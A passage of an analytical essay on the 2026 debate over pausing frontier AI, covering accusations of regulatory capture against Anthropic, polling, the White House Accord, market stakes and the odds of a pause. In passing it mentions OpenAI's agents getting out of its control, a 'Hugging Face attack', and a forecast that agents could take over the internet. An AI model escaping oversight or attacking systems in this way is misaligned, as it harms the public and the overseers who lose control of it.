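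The charge became more common in 2026 as the leading companies began asking for slower progress and binding rules. In August David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear of AI to get strict regulation that only Anthropic could easily follow. After Amodei defended himself in a post on X, Sacks added that a new agency would delay models in long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. He called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers.

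Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, set out the argument in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He objects to three of Amodei's proposals:

- **Tests before release.** Miller thinks only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that restrictions on open-weight models would push their users towards companies such as Anthropic.
- **Compliance rules.** Anthropic can hire staff to deal with complicated rules, but a ten-person start-up can't.
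- **Limits on chip exports.** These are supposed to preserve the American lead over China.

He compares this to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for cheap copies of them.

The comparison is fair for the first two proposals, if the rules apply to companies of every size, but it fits the third less well. Miller also argues that export limits led China to spend billions on its own chip industry and so created a stronger competitor. If he is right, the limits are a poor way to protect Anthropic.

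Critics have also pointed to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares as early as that autumn, Kahn reported. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, suggests several ways a slowdown could help such companies. It could let them concentrate on making money from their existing models, on which they have spent enormous sums. Expensive safety standards and chip limits could block smaller competitors, particularly Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown might also prevent a stricter law, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

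These benefits are real, but a company planning to sell shares has reasons both to support a pause and to oppose one. Investors would like less competition and lower research costs. But they also pay high prices for AI companies because they expect rapid growth, and they would have reason to pay less if a chief executive delayed the next model.

The same article suggests that companies could use a pause as a convenient excuse for AI models that had stopped improving. That looks wrong, because the models were still improving quickly. METR found in November that their time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

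The critics have financial interests too. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and investors in start-ups generally do better with fewer rules. When LeCun first made the charge, he worked for Meta, which published open-weight models, and he has since started his own AI company. Most people on both sides have a financial stake, and having one is not enough to show that someone is wrong.

### Amodei's answer

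According to Kahn, Amodei wrote his August post in response to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but thought regulation could help or hurt competition depending on its content.

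That answers Miller's point about the ten-person start-up well. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up under such a law would be in the last row of the table, where it gains on its larger rivals.

The design of the exemption still matters. A threshold based on training compute may not separate the leading companies from the rest, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A revenue threshold works better, but a medium-sized company that has just crossed it has the same fixed costs as Anthropic and far less money to cover them.

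Exemptions also do little for developers of open-weight models at the frontier. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a careful regulator would demand more evidence for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Amodei said he wanted to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. If the regulator demanded too much evidence, the rules would not leave that room, and Anthropic would benefit.

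Kahn adds that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco has food safety inspections and more than 3,000 restaurants, so rules need not destroy competition. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the example is weak evidence of how many AI companies would survive.

Amodei's defence is weakest on chip exports. Exempting small companies does not help DeepSeek or Alibaba, and his plan openly aims to preserve the American lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that lead even if Amodei's safety reasons for it were wrong, so outsiders should ask for the most independent evidence on this point.

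### Do the offers cost anything?

Gary Marcus, who proposed a pause on large-scale deployment in 2023, has objected that the companies' offers to slow down cost them nothing. This is a strong objection to conditional offers. If Anthropic would lose $10 billion in a global pause but thinks the other parties have only a 1% chance of agreeing, the expected cost of its offer is $100 million, and it might get that much back in good publicity.

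A company's conditional offer to pause is poor evidence of what it really wants. A sincere company would make its offer conditional for fear of being overtaken. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies want neutral rules that bind all of them at once, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would ask for the same rules.

The sacrifices a company makes without waiting for its rivals are more informative. Anthropic lost something by delaying pretraining, though outsiders can't tell how much. It probably lost more by pausing general releases, because that pause was still in force in early December while OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, and a company loses customers if it alone holds back its best product. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer is harder to count as a sacrifice, since the company had just lost control of its agents and needed to repair its systems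 anyway.

A person's record before they had anything to gain is also useful evidence. Achiam testified that after he argued with Musk in 2018, Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, gave him a golden jackass trophy for speaking up about safety. Amodei founded Anthropic three years later. He was evidently worried about racing before he had a lead to protect, though his present proposals could still be self-interested.

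### When a motive is evidence

An argument for a pause can be sound even if the person making it wants to get rich. The date Musk founded X.AI has no bearing on whether stronger models are dangerous. Much of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, and anyone can assess it without trusting Amodei or Altman.

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for a claim. Amodei's forecast that a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is partly a judgement, based on models and tests that outsiders can't fully see. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence behind METR's findings on how fast the company's research was speeding up. In such cases it is reasonable to ask whether the company would make the same claims if they weren't true.

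Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose you think it equally likely that a pause is needed and that it isn't. A company that would profit from a pause has a 60% chance of asking for one if it is needed, and a 50% chance if it isn't. After hearing the request, you should put the chance that a pause is needed at

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.5} \approx 55\%$$

A scientist with nothing to gain might ask with a 60% chance if a pause is needed, but only a 10% chance if it isn't. The same request should then move you to

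$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1} \approx 86\%$$

If a company would be equally likely to ask for a pause whether or not one is necessary, its request gives you no information, and if your estimate was 50% before the request, it should still be 50% afterward. The company's self-interest is a reason to ignore its request, but not a reason to believe a pause is unnecessary.

The accusation of self-interest needs the same test. Critics can say that a company that is behind wants a pause so it can catch up, and that a leader wants one so it can shut others out. One of these charges fits almost any company, so we learn very little from the accusation alone. It is informative when it predicts which terms the company will support or oppose. For example, a leader that wanted to shut out newcomers would oppose exemptions for small companies, and a company that wanted to catch up would insist on a limit just above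 the leader's best model.

Self-interest can also do the most damage in those details, because a small change to a threshold can decide which companies it applies to. Legislators could accept a company's argument that AI is dangerous and still have people with no stake in the industry set the limits.

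## How likely is a pause, and what is that judgement based on?

People who call an AI pause implausible may mean any of three things:

1. It won't happen, because companies and governments will choose not to pause.
2. It couldn't be made to work, because someone would cheat or the agreement would collapse.
3. It shouldn't happen, because it would do more harm than good.

Someone can consistently hold one of these views and reject the others. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter and later said he hadn't expected anyone to comply. The evidence for each view is also different. Opinion polls are some evidence of whether a pause will happen, but not of whether inspectors could catch cheating.

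Amodei has moved between these judgements. In November 2026 he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first bears on feasibility, and only if those states would refuse to stop.

By 6 December he thought a global, verified pause was desirable but unlikely to start or last. He still opposed an American one.

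He considers a global slowdown more realistic, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). In this scenario, democracies would regulate how fast their own companies develop AI. Chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) would hold China back enough to make that feasible. China would also slow itself a little, because AI is a political threat to the Communist Party. Only a small part of this depends on negotiation.

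The table sorts some of the people in the debate by what they meant.

| Who | Which pause | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2023 | Six months, all labs | Should happen, but won't | Nobody would agree to it |
| Gomez, 2023 | Six months, all labs | Couldn't be made to work | "Not plausibly implementable" |
| LeCun and Ng, 2023 | Six months, all labs | Shouldn't happen | Too early, and bad for research |
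| Trump, 2026 | An American slowdown | Shouldn't happen | China would gain an edge |
| Hodak, 2026 | The biggest training runs, indefinitely | Shouldn't happen | Making it work would take mass surveillance |
| Amodei, December 2026 | Global and verified | Should happen, but probably won't | China is unlikely to join |
| Hendrycks, 2026 | The biggest training runs, indefinitely | Should happen | Companies blocked narrower rules |
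| Lifland, 2026 | All AI research and development | Should happen as soon as possible | A year or two won't be enough to solve alignment |

Trump's view that a slowdown is a bad idea counts for more than the others, because a president's opposition is itself a large part of the reason a slowdown won't happen.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held this view in February 2026, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure. When the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

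The Hugging Face attack happened between those two polls and doesn't seem to have changed many minds, though the polls' questions weren't identical. Other pollsters got different numbers. In May, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a survey of voters in which only half said so.

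CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Still, a pause gets good support when pollsters ask about it by itself. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a proposal from "some experts" to stop building AI that would beat people at most tasks, but only until regulation was stronger. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% weren't sure. The question mentioned experts who want a pause but none who oppose one, which probably increased support.

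A few weeks later the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so many must have supported both.

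Asking people to choose gives a clearer picture. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours regulation, did this with 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The table gives some of the results, published in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | Standards, 66% to 21% |
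| A temporary ban, or no regulation | The ban, 63% to 17% |

A pause is therefore most voters' second choice. They prefer it to doing nothing, but would rather have rules.

That is less of a defeat for a pause than it looks, because a strict enough rule can amount to one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case of that kind, the condition would stop such work for now. (Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, so the true figure is probably lower.)

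Voters also seem less worried about China than their president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, who generally preferred safety rules even if America might lose its lead.

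The parties are more divided over an international agreement. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so one party couldn't pass it alone.

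### Why popular support has produced so little

Most people don't vote on AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' main concerns before the November 2026 midterms were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. A senator may therefore lose few votes by ignoring a two-thirds majority on AI, but AI companies will certainly lobby any senator who supports a pause.

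Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue either. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This could change quickly, because a party would gain from winning over even part of that 39%, but at present neither has a strong electoral reason to try.

Data centres are the exception. They became a prominent subject in several major election races in 2026, and in one poll 72% of people opposed having an AI data centre in their community, EconoTimes reports. A data centre is easier to campaign against than a training run because it has a fixed location with people living nearby, and local officials can often refuse permission to build it.

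Some of this opposition is conditional too. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of respondents would ban a local data centre if it would otherwise be built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to let the company build. The safeguards included both protections for workers and measures against extreme risks, so the result doesn't show which safeguards people cared about.

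Halting data centre construction would be a poor substitute for a development pause, because companies could go on training models with the chips they already have. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county. A national halt would do more, because it would slow the growth of computing power, but it would limit chips for serving customers as well as chips for research. Its main value for people who want a pause may be political, since it would show that voters can stop part of the industry.

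### The White House Accord

The federal government's main agreement with the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not just superintelligence in the usual sense, and that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use it.

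In early December the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amodei writes that the Accord also recommends something like the embedded evaluators he proposed in September.

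None of these steps limits how fast a company may train, use or release its models. They also remain voluntary, so a company that missed the December deadline would face no penalty under the Accord, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

The Accord does more to make a pause workable than to make one likely. A slowdown would need people inside the companies who know what normal work looks like and can tell when it has stopped, and the auditors could later fill that role.

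### The money at stake

Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI. If a pause made those shares fall by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10% even if no other share moved. Many voters have pensions in that market, and they would notice such a fall much sooner than any reduction in risk from AI.

The size of the loss would depend on what was paused. Under Hendrycks's proposal, companies could keep selling their existing models, so firms that make chips and build data centres would probably lose the most. A pause on releases would hurt AI companies more. But share prices reflect expected growth, and either pause would make investors less sure of that growth.

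Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes a fear that duties to shareholders would crowd out safety once OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to a photograph caption in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), and 11 days later the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its decision shows that a listed company can slow down briefly, but a six-week delay that left other research running is weak evidence about whether shareholders would accept a two-year pause.

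### How well did the 2023 judgement hold up?

In 2023 most people thought no AI company would do what the open letter asked, and none did. More than three and a half years later, the companies have not jointly halted training.

Events in 2026 count against the broader judgement that AI companies and governments would never hold anything back. OpenAI halted some of its training, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, and the US government delayed releases by both companies. In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. Within days, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". By late July, according to Axios, Altman was telling reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. AsiaOne reported that he and Musk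 later endorsed Amodei's September essay.

Opinion changed most among people who thought a slowdown shouldn't happen. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he changed his mind about slowing down because the models had changed. The doubt that a pause could work has not been tested. Every halt in 2026 was one that a company could make by itself or a government could impose on its own companies, so nobody has found out whether rivals would keep to a joint pause.

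Political judgements about arms control have shifted in a similar way. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Governments that held such beliefs later accepted international inspections of a kind they had never allowed before. The Hugging Face attack seems to have shifted AI companies' views somewhat in the same way, but Trump continued to oppose a slowdown after it.

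### Putting odds on a pause

The likelihood of a pause depends on who stops what, and for how long. Individual companies have already halted part of their work for a few weeks on several occasions, and this will very probably happen again. Amodei's "very low" seems about right for the chance, over the next two years, of a verified halt to large training runs in both the United States and China that lasts a year or more. Neither government has offered such a halt, the inspections needed to verify one don't exist, and Trump is due to remain president until January 2029.

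An American law that slows companies down falls somewhere in between. Voters want rules, and two of the leading companies have asked for them. But a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, and he could more easily accept testing and audits than a limit on research.

Amodei's phrase also contains two forecasts, and it helps to separate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a global pause begins, and a 30% chance that it then lasts two years. The chance of a two-year pause is

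$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%$$

These numbers are invented, and different events would change each of them. A frightening accident could make governments much more willing to begin a pause without helping them detect cheating. Better inspections would mainly improve the chance that the pause lasts. So would agreeing in advance how it should end, though Finke points out that some people see the lack of such an agreement as an obstacle to signing at all.

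A pause can be worth pursuing even if the chance of getting one is only 3%. If a two-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, a 3% chance of getting one lowers the expected risk by 0.15 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves about 12 million lives on average. This is the best defence of Amodei's "we should try". It fails if trying does a similar amount of harm, for instance by using up the support that a modest national law needed.

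### Does calling a pause impossible help to make it so?

If each company or country will pause only when it expects the others to, a forecast that nobody will pause can come true because it is widely believed. In the game from the discussion of rivals, when the gain from racing alone is small (*T* = 2), pausing is the better choice if the chance that the other side pauses is above one half. Suppose each side puts that chance at 60%. Pausing is then worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.6, so both pause. If confident statements that a pause is impossible lower the estimate to 40%, and the game is otherwise unchanged, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race.

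"Pacing the Frontier" can be read as an attempt to shift expectations the other way. Before July 2026, an employee who wanted a slowdown could easily have believed that staff at rival companies would dismiss the idea. Afterwards, they could see that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed.

But optimism makes no difference if the gain from racing alone is large (*T* = 4), because each side then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. Optimism is also no substitute for an inspection system. A country that paused because it had persuaded itself to trust its rival could end up with the worst outcome in the table if the rival kept racing.

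It also matters whose expectations change. Bryson Gillette found that 67% of Americans expected someone to build superhuman AI and only 23% expected that something would prevent it. Yet 64% thought it should never be developed, or only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Those who knew most about AI's present abilities were the most likely to expect superhuman AI, at 77%, and they also showed stronger support for heavy regulation. So ordinary people don't seem to give up on wanting limits just because they expect superhuman AI to be built anyway. A chief executive deciding whether to start the next training run is in a different position, because the best decision may depend on what competitors do.

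This doesn't justify exaggerating the chance of a pause, since a company that believed one was coming might hurry to finish a large training run first or stock up on chips. Someone who thinks a pause is unlikely can say so without making it much less likely if they also say what would change their mind. Unlike a flat "We won't pause", an offer such as "We will pause if you do, and here is how you can check" gives a rival a reason to wait, provided the offer is specific enough to test. Amodei's December post includes the condition but does not yet specify the terms.
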